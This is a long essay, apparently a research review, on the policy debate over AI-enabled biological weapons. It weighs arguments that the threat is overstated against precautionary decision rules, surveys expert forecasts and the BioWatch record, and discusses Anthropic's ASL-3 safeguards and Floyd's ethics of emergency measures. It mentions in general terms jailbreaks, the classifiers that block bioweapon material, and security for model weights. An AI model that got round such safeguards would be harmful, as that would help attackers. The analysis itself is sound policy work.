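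Both may also give their opponents a reason to talk about motives. Wilke says fear sells newsletter subscriptions. Jha has founded a company that aims to detect new biological threats, so he might gain from public concern. These are reasons to check each side's claims, but they aren't evidence of how viruses behave.

### What imagined attacks displace

Arnold and Mauroni focus less on what AI could do than on what officials neglect while discussing it. They say that technical advisers with experience of unconventional weapons guided American policy during the Cold War, but that after the attacks of September 2001, speculative work, often by people from neighbouring or unrelated fields, became authoritative. When the invasion of Iraq uncovered no such weapons, policymakers lost interest, although Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran continued to develop or use them. The United States then had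 to improvise when it faced chemical weapons in Syria.

Critics who play down these threats argue that new threat scenarios seldom bring more funding. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, so preparing for hypothetical weapons leaves less money to protect soldiers against the weapons that other countries already have.

Arnold and Mauroni want officials to separate the possible from the plausible by testing a scenario's main assumptions before basing a strategy on it, especially when those assumptions are new and no real incidents support them. This would screen out much loose speculation. But a new kind of attack has no record of incidents before it first happens, so officials who relied too heavily on the record would miss the first one.

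The article also describes a long loss of expertise. Congress ended an annual report on countering the spread of these weapons in 2013. A series of conferences that brought technical and policy staff together lapsed after 2023, and in 2024 the government stopped funding a University of Maryland database on attacks by non-state groups. More recently, the Trump administration has moved to shrink or close specialist offices, including some in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI. Arnold and Mauroni think these losses have made it easier for exaggerated claims to dominate. That is plausible, but it means talk about AI is more a result of the neglect than its cause. Several of the losses came before AI-enabled weapons were much in the news, and ending the warnings about AI would not restore the lost expertise.

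In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni also calls himself generally a sceptic for now, after reading many accounts of how inadequate AI-generated products are. Better products would undermine that reason for doubt but not the complaint about neglected weapons, since Russia's use of chloropicrin would need attention however capable AI became.

### Whom a security label can hurt

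The critics' case also depends on how alarm affects people. In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the international relations scholar Stefan Elbe examined efforts to present the AIDS pandemic as an international security issue. He thought the language of security could help by raising awareness and bringing in resources for international AIDS programmes.

The same language could endanger people who had the virus. It shifted the response from civil society towards military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override civil liberties. It also made help depend on donor countries' national interest rather than on concern for the sick. A government that thinks of AIDS as a security problem has a reason to treat its soldiers and elites first, since they maintain security. Calling the disease an overwhelming threat also worked against campaigners trying to get the public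 to see it as a normal illness.

Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not resolve the dilemma. The theory can show the effects of the security label, but not how to weigh money for treatment against a loss of liberty when the same patients might experience both. He hoped that people who knew the dangers of linking AIDS to security could do so in ways that reduced at least some of them.

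AIDS was killing enormous numbers of people, and Elbe worried about who would respond to it and on what terms. His article therefore gives more support to critics who want to keep a danger within ordinary politics than to critics who say the danger is small. But if a security label can hurt people when the threat is real, it can also hurt them when the threat is exaggerated, and then there may be no benefit to offset the harm.

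It is also unclear how far these dangers materialized. Rushton, who studied how the United Nations discussed AIDS, questions whether the disease was ever fully securitized there. Scholars often treat Security Council Resolution 1308, from 2000, as the decisive moment, but he finds the Council's action more subtle and says that security did not become the UN system's dominant approach to the disease.

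Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, discuss a possible rule for such cases. Treating a disease as a security threat may involve suspending ordinary rights, so one could argue for treating only rapidly spreading pathogens this way. This rule would exclude a slow epidemic such as AIDS, but not the contagious engineered virus that Smith fears. Anyone who accepted it would still have to decide how likely such a virus is.

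### What the United States bought after 2001

The United States has already had one long period of alarm about bioterrorism. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, federal spending on preventing and defending against biological weapons rose from about $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001 to almost $5 billion in 2002. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put the total for civilian biodefence from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion, including an estimate for 2013 and a budget request for 2014.

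Ouagrham-Gormley says several projects that followed the 2001 attacks were costly and ineffective. She doesn't name them, but BioWatch fits the description. DHS first deployed it in 2003 to give early notice of an airborne attack. Units in cities around the country draw air through filters, which technicians take to public health laboratories for analysis. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the system had cost about $1 billion by 2012.

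Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that DHS had no reliable information about whether BioWatch could detect an attack. DHS officials, citing computer models, said it could detect a catastrophic one. But GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) points out that none of the modelling studies was designed to use results from tests of the actual system. GAO told DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until it had established what the system could do. GAO eventually closed that recommendation as not implemented, though it acknowledged DHS had made some progress.

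BioWatch also made 149 mistaken detections between 2003 and 2014. Officials had denied that these were false positives, arguing that the system had detected something, even if it was harmless. But scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called them false positives, according to the newspaper's report on the audit, *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015).

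DHS meanwhile planned an automated version. Its estimated lifetime cost rose from $2.1 billion in 2009 to $5.8 billion in 2011, though GAO notes that only the later figure allowed for risk, so the two are not strictly comparable. DHS cancelled this version in April 2014. GAO's *Biodefense* found that a later replacement project had trouble with false alarms too, because pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals similar to those of a dangerous agent.

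The record shows that fear of an attack can keep a programme funded for years without good evidence that it works. It does not prove that the threat was exaggerated, since a country facing a serious danger can still buy a bad detector.

The best defence of the wider spending is that most of it also served other purposes. Sell and Watson separate programmes concerned only with deliberate attacks, such as BioWatch and research on anthrax vaccines, from those with broader aims, such as preparing hospitals for emergencies and basic research on infectious disease. The first group received $13.9 billion and the second $64.9 billion, so more than four-fifths of the money went to work that could have been useful even if no terrorist ever used a pathogen.

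The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, defended the spending more directly. Its paper *Avoiding the Plague* admits that the rapid growth after 2001 seems to have brought significant waste, but argues that the government could usefully spend another $1 billion to $5 billion a year, mainly on medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines.

Officials now plan around this overlap. The federal office for health emergencies, ASPR (2026), assigns about 65% of its estimated five-year funding need to emerging infectious diseases and to work that would help against many threats. Pandemic influenza is the largest single threat on its list. People in public health also currently worry that there is too little money. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that many people have criticized deep cuts to preparedness during recent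 outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola.

Sell and Watson's figures don't show that the money went where it would do the most good. The 2014 request included $250 million for Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures against deliberate attacks, and a $122.5 million cut to hospital preparedness. But public health might have received much less without the fear of terrorism, since spending nearly quadrupled in the year after the anthrax letters.

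The critics disagree about whether the overlap between defences against natural and engineered disease is a good thing. Arnold and Mauroni object that the loose word "biothreat" lets the Pentagon spend defence funds on natural outbreaks. Wilke, by contrast, wants more work that protects people from both natural and engineered viruses.

### Reassurance as a form of protection

These writers see arguing a threat down as a way of protecting people. Arnold and Mauroni think it would let soldiers and officials prepare for weapons that already exist. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks more accurate assessments would also spare useful medical and industrial research from needless restrictions. Elbe's analysis suggests that patients may keep their liberties and their place in the queue for treatment if officials don't regard them as a security problem. These writers could all answer Kaelber's charge of complacency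 by saying they want people to worry about something else or to respond differently.

Ouagrham-Gormley offers the most specific alternative. She doesn't consider AI benign, but she opposes regulation as a first response and wants governments to make it harder for weapons programmes to acquire expertise and combine the stages of their work. Export controls do this by forcing a covert programme to buy equipment from many suppliers. The pieces may not work well together, and the programme loses time on further experiments. She would also add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. She says that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, merely expecting inspectors or police could lead a programme to halt work, move equipment or destroy material. By the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count, prevention of this kind received less than 2% of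 US federal bioweapons-related funding in the years after 2001.

Before governments regulate AI in biology, Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to watch scientists use it in real experiments and record where it helps and where they get stuck. This would improve on arguing from worst cases, but it takes time, and the models may change during the study. Inspections and export controls, which she also proposes, don't have to wait for the results because they would hinder a weapons programme whether or not it used AI.

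However, a critic cannot count on a government to follow such advice. Officials who decide that bioterrorism is a minor problem may spend the savings on chemical defence or inspections, or may cut the budget. Since most American biodefence money also paid for other health and security work, a critic who persuaded Congress that an attack was unlikely could cost hospitals some of the funds they use in natural epidemics.

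## The case for precaution when the two errors cost unequal amounts

How much Congress should spend on preventing an attack depends on how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do, and what prevention would cost. A critic who persuades Congress that an attack is unlikely therefore hasn't shown that it should spend nothing. Many people who worry about AI-enabled biological weapons argue for precaution, which means acting against a possible serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is. Their main reason is that false reassurance does far more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes money and may hamper research, but false reassurance about an engineered epidemic could lead to many thousands of deaths.

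### The decision rule

Suppose a harm has a probability p of happening in a given year if nobody does anything new, and that it would cause a loss L. The expected loss, the average over many such years, is p × L. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means 1,000 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die.

Now suppose a government can adopt a measure that costs C a year and removes a fraction e of the risk. The expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L, but the government also pays C. It comes out ahead if the loss it avoids is larger than what it pays:

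p × e × L > C

Comparing the two errors leads to the same rule. A government that pays for the measure when no epidemic is coming loses C. A government that goes without the measure when an epidemic is coming loses e × L, minus the C it saved. If each error counts in proportion to its probability, the government should act when p × (e × L − C) is larger than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to p × e × L > C.

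Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest probability at which the measure is worthwhile, C ÷ (e × L). If the loss is ten times as large, a tenth of the probability is enough. Comparing deaths with dollars requires a value for each life. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a US government figure of about $8.75 million, which makes 100,000 deaths a loss of $875 billion. A measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk is then worthwhile if the yearly probability is above about 0.23%. If the epidemic would kill 10 million people, the threshold falls to about 0.0023%, or one chance in 44,000.

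So people can think an attack very improbable and still have good reason to pay for preventing it. They only need to judge whether its probability is above or below the threshold. Two experts who put the probability at 1% and 5% disagree a good deal about the danger, but both estimates justify a measure that is worthwhile above 0.23%. Kathleen Vogel's judgement that AI-enabled weapons are a distant possibility is hard to use here because nobody can compare "distant" with a threshold.

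The other quantities need evidence too. With BioWatch, for example, nobody knew e. If e was close to zero, the system was a poor purchase no matter how bad an attack would have been.

### What the forecasts imply

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first with no special assumption and then assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability. The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column multiplies each one by 100,000 deaths, the survey's threshold for an epidemic.

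| Assumption | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% | 400 |

Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private (the weights are the numbers that make a trained model work). They would also protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

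The package lowers the risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%, averting at least 850 expected deaths a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the 0.4% figure for the influenza scenario, so the matching baseline is 1.25%. The abstract mentions 1.5% and 0.4% but not 1.25%, and a reader who subtracted one from the other would get 1,100 deaths. In the terms of the rule, p is 1.25%, e is 68% and L is at least 100,000 deaths. At $8.75 million a life, the package would be worth its cost up to about $7.4 billion a year.

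That figure applies if AI has already taught half of non-experts to make influenza virus. At the baseline risk of 0.3%, even perfect safeguards could avert only 300 expected deaths a year if the epidemic killed 100,000 people. But 100,000 is a minimum. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 2.5 million deaths, which would raise the effect of the 0.85 points to more than 21,000 expected deaths a year. The answer therefore depends much more on the assumed size of the epidemic than on the choice between any two rows of the table.

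Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. But when the researchers and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had done so by April 2025. Based on the experts' earlier answers, their median estimate of the yearly risk should then have risen from 0.3% to as much as 1.5%. This supports precaution, since a government that had waited for the date most experts gave would have acted more than five years late. But the experts may have pictured the more capable AI of the 2030s when they gave the 1.5% figure, and a model that passes one written test early may be less dangerous than the AI they pictured.

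Forecasters have also erred by overestimating how well novices would do with chatbots. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results of a laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with access to chatbots to complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. After learning that the chatbots had made no significant difference, the 65 who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed.

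Even a change as small as 0.3% to 0.2% can reverse a decision. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the $1 billion measure has a threshold of 0.23%, so it would have been worthwhile before the trial but not after it. If the epidemic would kill 10 million, the measure would be worthwhile either way.

The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, halving the risk would be worth about $22 million a year if the risk is 0.005% and $4.4 billion if it is 1%. A government can't choose between these sums just by knowing that an epidemic would do far more harm than a false alarm.

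### Building up the probability step by step

Righetti, who works at the AI research organization GovAI, breaks the overall probability into separate estimates. For a lone attacker or very small group, he estimates how many people there are of various kinds and what share could make a virus in a laboratory. He then estimates what share would be caught by the authorities or otherwise stopped, how many of the rest would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. Multiplying these numbers gives p, and a further estimate of deaths gives L.

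He estimates that about 89,000 people could now do the work without being stopped. He puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15% and expected deaths at about 2,000 a year, a risk he considers much less pressing than other public health problems. He then supposes that AI makes another 10% of science and engineering graduates able to make influenza virus and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people would rise to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1%, and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. The monetary cost of the 12,000 additional deaths would be about $100 billion a year.

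One of Righetti's estimates conflicts with Amodei's view that people able to release a plague seldom want to. Righetti thinks that, among people with the necessary skill, biologists with laboratory doctorates are currently about ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. But there are only about 150,000 of these biologists, against about 20 million other graduates, so most of the added risk in his scenario still comes from the other graduates.

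In the model, ability and willingness also matter more together than separately. If a tenth of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If instead the only change were that one capable graduate in a million tried each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. A critic who shows that AI gives novices little practical skill therefore cuts the combined estimate by more than half, because greater willingness to attack does much less damage among people who can't carry out an attack.

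Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts, including Vogel, and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with a median of 8,000. He chose the experts for their different views, but they read his reasoning first, which may have moved their estimates closer to his. He concludes that the danger "demands action, but not overreaction", and favours specific safeguards that leave most medical and scientific uses of AI alone. He compares them to seat belt laws, which made driving safer without banning cars.

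### Amodei's argument from scale

Amodei argues from the size of the possible loss rather than from an exact probability. His most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing ones. Existing enzymes might be unable to break such organisms down, so they could spread uncontrollably and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that somebody could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time. He grants that such risks are obscure and may seem unlikely (a tiny p in the rule), but says the consequences (L) are so large that they deserve to be treated as a first-class risk.

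With more familiar pathogens, Amodei adds up small chances across many people. The wish to kill as many people as possible may be extremely rare, he writes, but "it only has to materialize once". Suppose a million people could carry out an attack and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of at least one successful attack would be nearly 10% in the first year and about 63% over ten years. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries about the risk over several years.

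A catastrophe requires an attack that works, not just one person who wants to kill millions. Righetti estimates that only about one attempt in five would start an epidemic, even if the attackers were capable and nobody stopped them. The case for precaution still holds if enough people are capable, but it must be based on the number of successful attacks rather than the number of people who want to carry one out.

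Amodei also disputes the claim, made by sceptics in 2023, that Google already supplied all the necessary information. He says this was never true. The sceptics then said that language models offered theoretical knowledge but little help with obtaining a weapon. He replies that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models may already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The added danger depends on how likely success was to begin with.

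Another objection is that checks elsewhere could stop an attacker. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies supplied an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports compulsory screening of such orders, but as an addition to safeguards on AI. The rule supports his position only in part, because screening reduces the benefit of those safeguards. If screening halves the risk and a safeguard on AI would halve the rest, the safeguard removes a quarter of the original risk. That is half the benefit it would have had without screening, for the same burden.

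Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. He gives much the same reasons as Olvera's practitioners, and adds that an attack might take months of patient work. He calls this lack of motive "very flimsy protection" because motives can change, and because terrorists with a cause, such as the hijackers of September 2001, will put in a lot of time and effort. But his reply shows only that p could rise, not that it is high now.

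He does not think a large possible loss justifies every measure. He rejects the slogan "No action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake", partly because that attitude provokes a backlash. A company that adopts a safeguard voluntarily mostly spends its own money, but regulation can destroy economic value and impose costs on people who doubt the danger, and he accepts that they may be right. Regulation can also backfire, so e could be negative. In January 2026 he therefore wanted governments to start by requiring transparency from AI companies.

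Amodei goes further in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. After a new Anthropic model showed that AI posed serious risks to cybersecurity, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". He now wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for biological and other dangers, and governments to have the power to block a model that fails. He says a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main sources of risk. In other words, he thinks harm has become more likely since then, and regulation more likely to work.

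### Anthropic's safeguards before proof

Anthropic made a precautionary decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on the company to show that a model did not need the protections.

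Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections but "could not rule out the need". Its previous model had been far enough below the threshold to go without them. Opus 4 did better on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when the model went on sale. The company activated the protections early because it wanted them ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in improving them.

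The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding ways around them. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes a file as large as the weights harder to copy unnoticed.

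These measures have drawbacks. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic lets vetted organizations apply for exemptions. They also need computing power, and Amodei says that for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. But the decision was easy to reverse, and Anthropic said at the time that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. In that case, the company would have lost some money and temporarily inconvenienced some biologists.

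In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the same level of protection, this time because of "the model's demonstrated capabilities", as Transformer reports. This doesn't prove that Opus 4 needed it, since Opus 4.6 was a later and stronger model. Anthropic also said it was unsure how well help measured in tests predicts help in the real world. But by the time the company had firmer grounds for using the safeguards, it had months of practice with them. Anthropic rewrote the policy behind the decision in February 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May.

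Anthropic could make the decision alone, but a company may do the calculation differently from a government because it pays the whole cost of its classifiers, while most of the loss from an epidemic would fall on other people. Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing their classifiers, and he points out that no rule required companies to keep them. He sees this as a reason for government action, though he prefers voluntary steps where they work.

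### Harms and releases that nobody can undo

The case for precaution is stronger when a mistake is permanent. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish between catastrophes that affect about a tenth of the world's population, from which humanity could eventually recover, and existential ones, from which it never could. People usually learn to control a technology partly by seeing what goes wrong, but they could not use the lesson after an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers therefore prioritize preventing improbable disasters of this kind, alongside work on present harms.

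In this strict form, the argument covers only a small part of the debate over biological threats. It applies to mirror life and perhaps to the collapse of civilization that Noah Smith fears. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people, or even 2.5 million, would leave survivors who could improve their defences. A milder version applies to these epidemics too, because deaths are irreversible, while a government that overspends on prevention can cut the budget the next year.

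Releasing a model's weights is also hard to undo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a classifier or withdraw the model if someone discovers a danger. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall other people's copies or stop them from running the model without its safeguards. Theft has the same result, which is why ASL-3 includes security for the weights as well as monitoring of users. Developers of open-source biological design tools can't recall copies or enforce safeguards either, and Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between a tool's openness and its potential for misuse.

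The decision rule then has to cover more than one year. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If its developer discovers the problem after a year and withdraws the model, the total is 100 expected deaths. If the weights are public and the added risk lasts ten years, the total is 1,000. The added risk might fade sooner, because defences could improve or other public models could make this one irrelevant.

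A developer who is unsure can keep a model private and publish it later, but can't take it back once it is published. This favours waiting when a study could settle the question fairly soon. However, vaccine researchers may have to do without the model in the meantime, and C should include their lost work.

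## The case for judging the threat first and limiting the response

A developer can respond to the danger without declaring an emergency by keeping a model private while researchers test it. Governments can also take many measures against biological weapons without deciding whether Noah Smith or Claus Wilke is right, but they need a much stronger justification for locking down a city or bombing a data center. Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, has tried to work out what that justification must include.

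### From describing emergencies to judging them

In 2006, writing as Rita Taureck, Floyd argued that moral criticism had no bearing on securitization theory as an analytical tool. Her doctoral research on American environmental policy gave her reasons to go further. As a student she had assumed that the environment would benefit if governments treated it as a security issue. But as she told the interviewer Mitja Sardoc in *The ethics of securitisation*, she found that under President Clinton "environmental security" mainly meant that the Defense Department cleaned up its own toxic bases. Under George W. Bush the subject largely disappeared from defence policy without returning to ordinary public debate, which she thought was worse.

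She therefore held that neither securitization nor desecuritization is good in itself. Her article *Towards a consequentialist evaluation of security* (2007) divides each into positive and negative kinds. *The Morality of Security* (2019) replaces this division with a theory of just securitization, modelled on the principles philosophers use to judge wars.

Floyd also came to disagree with Huysmans about what critics should argue. She told Sardoc that a critic who keeps to the original theory can explain how officials construct a threat but cannot reply that the threat isn't real. She finds this needlessly limiting. Describing the harm that security measures do is unlikely to persuade officials who believe that immigrants are dangerous to change course, so the critic's best starting point is to show that immigrants pose no threat.

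On this view, Wilke is right to argue about virology, because the size of the danger matters most. But a critic who argues on these terms has to accept that the danger is serious if the evidence shows it is. Floyd thinks a standing preference for desecuritization is no use against a real threat.

### Five conditions for an emergency

In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd sets out five conditions that a government or other actor must meet before it may securitize an issue. By securitization she means the use of exceptional measures, which most reasonable people would reject in normal times because of the harm they cause or risk. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she applied the conditions to the British lockdown of March and April 2020.

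| Condition | What it requires | The British lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | A sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of something | Met: excess mortality in England was over 100% |
| Just referent | People, or an institution, species or ecosystem that serves basic human needs | Met by the British people |
| Right intention | A sincere aim of protecting them | Met: the government had little or nothing to gain |
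| Proportionality | More expected good than expected harm | Probably met at first, but not indefinitely |
| Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful alternatives | Arguably met, compared with voluntary shielding |

Floyd did not accept every claim made for the lockdown. She doubted that COVID threatened the existence of the National Health Service, because an overwhelmed hospital system would still have been the same institution. The people at risk were patients who could not get care. She also thought a government had to keep reassessing whether its response was proportionate, since the harm to the economy and to people with other illnesses grew every day.

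An emergency that meets all five conditions is permissible, but further rules govern how officials conduct it. Their measures must address only the threat in question, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Once the threat is gone, they must end the measures, preferably with a public announcement, and try to repair the damage. If the emergency was unjust from the start, they must end it immediately.

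The theory requires a real threat, meaning one that the available evidence supports. Floyd (2024), in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, points out that nobody could prepare for anything if certainty were necessary. Governments build roads and schools for the population they expect, and some of those forecasts turn out wrong. By this standard, a warning about AI could justify action even if no attack followed.

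The first condition differs from the decision rule for precaution, p × e × L > C, under which a large enough loss can make up for almost any small probability. Floyd requires the probability to be "sufficiently high" before she will consider an emergency at all, which should rule out drastic action against remote catastrophes. But she gives no figure, so careful readers could disagree about whether the 0.3% a year that Williams and colleagues' experts gave for a large epidemic is high enough. If the required probability falls as the possible loss rises, her condition becomes much more like the decision rule.

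Floyd's proportionality condition is strict because it counts only protection from the stated threat as a benefit. Most American biodefence money also paid for hospitals or general research on infectious disease. These other benefits are a good argument for the spending, but under her rule they couldn't help to justify a curfew or compulsory vaccination against an engineered virus.

Selgelid and Enemark (2008) also want to limit when governments use draconian measures against disease. They warn that the word "security" loses its force if people use it too loosely, and they discuss a rule that would reserve it for rapidly spreading pathogens. Floyd's conditions depend instead on how badly a disease threatens people and whether milder measures would work as well, so a slow epidemic could meet them but a fast, mild one would not.

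### When failing to act is wrong

A state that is permitted to declare an emergency is not always obliged to. In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, Floyd (2019) looks for the point at which it becomes obliged by examining three versions of the principle that war should be a last resort.

The strictest version of the duty to securitize requires a state to exhaust every alternative first. A state can nearly always try something else, or try the same thing for longer, so it would almost never have the duty. Floyd rejects this version because a disease as contagious as the Black Death could put everyone at risk, and a state that held back would fail its citizens. The weakest version creates a duty as soon as emergency measures look like the best option. But a state might give them a 51% chance of success and ordinary politics a 49% chance, and Floyd doesn't think so small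 a difference could oblige it to infringe people's rights.

She settles on a version between these, in which a state must securitize if the other conditions hold and it has tried plausible, less harmful measures that failed. Trying them gives the state better evidence than prediction can, and may reduce the threat enough to make an emergency unnecessary. Until those measures have failed, she thinks there is value in leaving governments a choice, so she judged the first British lockdown permissible but not obligatory. The government could have tried voluntary shielding first, and would have had a duty to impose a lockdown only if that had failed.

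*States and the Obligation to Securitize* explains that the duty to securitize depends on an earlier duty to deal with the threat by ordinary means. A state that does nothing cannot escape blame by arguing that it never reached the last resort. Floyd wants the public to be able to hold governments to account for failing to declare emergencies when they should have, as well as for declaring them when they shouldn't have.

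Floyd admits that delay can cost lives. She makes an exception where a state already has enough evidence that milder measures won't work. A government under missile attack does not have to try diplomacy before it shoots the missiles down. Otherwise, how long a state must try milder measures depends on how quickly it could tell that they were failing. In her example of a dengue epidemic, officials could tell from new infections within days or weeks, while with climate change they might need 18 months or more.

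Floyd suggests that ordinary measures against terrorism have failed if the number of attacks, including foiled ones, doesn't fall. This test is hard to apply to biological attacks because there have been too few for anyone to detect a change. A government could have a useless policy for years without knowing it, and the first clear evidence of failure might be an epidemic. Officials would need other tests, such as placing trial orders for dangerous DNA or checking whether AI safeguards stop people from getting harmful instructions. These can show that a particular barrier is weak, but not how many people would try to get past it.

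The duty Floyd describes falls on states and other bodies that can act. She counts scholars among those who may press for an emergency, discourage one or call for its end. A critic who discourages one could contribute to a government's failure to meet the duty, but doesn't personally break it. On Floyd's account, the government's failure would be more serious if the critic had also opposed the ordinary measures that should have come first.

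### What her critics say

The criminologist Ian Loader, in a symposium on Floyd's book, doubts that officials would stop to apply her conditions. He argues that in emergencies, as in moral panics, people feel they must act at once. Gathering evidence and comparing alternatives takes time, and officials may deny that they are doing anything exceptional. Floyd replies that two weeks passed between when Boris Johnson first advised people with symptoms to stay at home and when the British lockdown took legal effect. She adds that governments usually try to justify their wars by moral or legal principles because those principles are so well known. Governments often abuse them, but the public can still use them to criticize a war.

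Loader's objection is strongest once an outbreak has begun. Governments have had years to consider AI-enabled biological weapons, so they have time to decide in advance what evidence would justify which measures. However, they don't agree about the evidence. Baciu (2024), in *The Duty to Secure*, asks from whose perspective a cause is supposed to be just, and doubts that Floyd's appeal to objective threats can work when politics is so contested.

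Floyd answers that a government should set out its reasons and evidence in public and ask what a reasonable person would conclude. She also suggests keeping records of past threats, the measures governments tried and how long they tried them. This would expose weak arguments, but reasonable people may still read the same thin evidence differently. Much of the evidence about pathogens is also too dangerous to publish.

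Another objection is that emergency measures become permanent. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras gives the example of United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. It obliged every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing, and it set up a committee to monitor those states. More obligations and offices followed, and the UN always renews the mandates that have time limits. De Londras points out that nobody designed these measures to be temporary, so a theory about exceptional measures may not cover them.

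Floyd largely concedes this. She agrees that somebody needs to develop an ethics for security measures below the level of an emergency, though she doubts that one theory could cover both these and emergency measures. She thinks winding down counterterrorism would be politically difficult but possible, perhaps by turning the institutions towards another real threat, but she isn't sure that this would be morally justifiable. April Arnold and Al Mauroni propose something similar when they ask officials to pay less attention to AI and more to Russian and Chinese weapons. The institutions would keep their budgets and powers but address a different threat.

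Paul Roe, a security scholar, points out that in ordinary politics a legislature can debate a bill at length and still pass a harmful law. Floyd accepts this but replies that such a law is not securitization if nobody presented the issue as a threat to survival. Her answer keeps the definitions clear but does little to help the people the law harms. Keeping biosecurity within normal procedure gives opponents a chance to be heard but does not guarantee a fair result.

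The harms of security measures also tend to fall on people with little power. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, French measures affected Arabs and Muslims more than others. Floyd's rules give suspects and bystanders some protection by requiring proportionality and respect for human rights. But proportionality compares total harm with total benefit, so a measure could pass that test even if one small group bore nearly all the harm, unless it violated one of the rights she lists.

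The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale argues that the theory may even stop oppressed groups from defending themselves. She considers whether African Americans could justly treat white supremacy as an existential threat, and worries that a weak group facing a powerful state would never have a reasonable chance of success. Floyd says this misreads the condition, which requires only that a group have a better chance than less harmful methods would give it, even if that chance is small. So her theory can permit resistance that will probably fail. The same test would let a government adopt a harsh measure with poor prospects if every alternative looked worse, which makes proportionality even more important.

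### A measure that needs no emergency

Much of this difficulty disappears when a measure is mild enough for ordinary law, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This could stop the teenager in Smith's story however good his AI model was.

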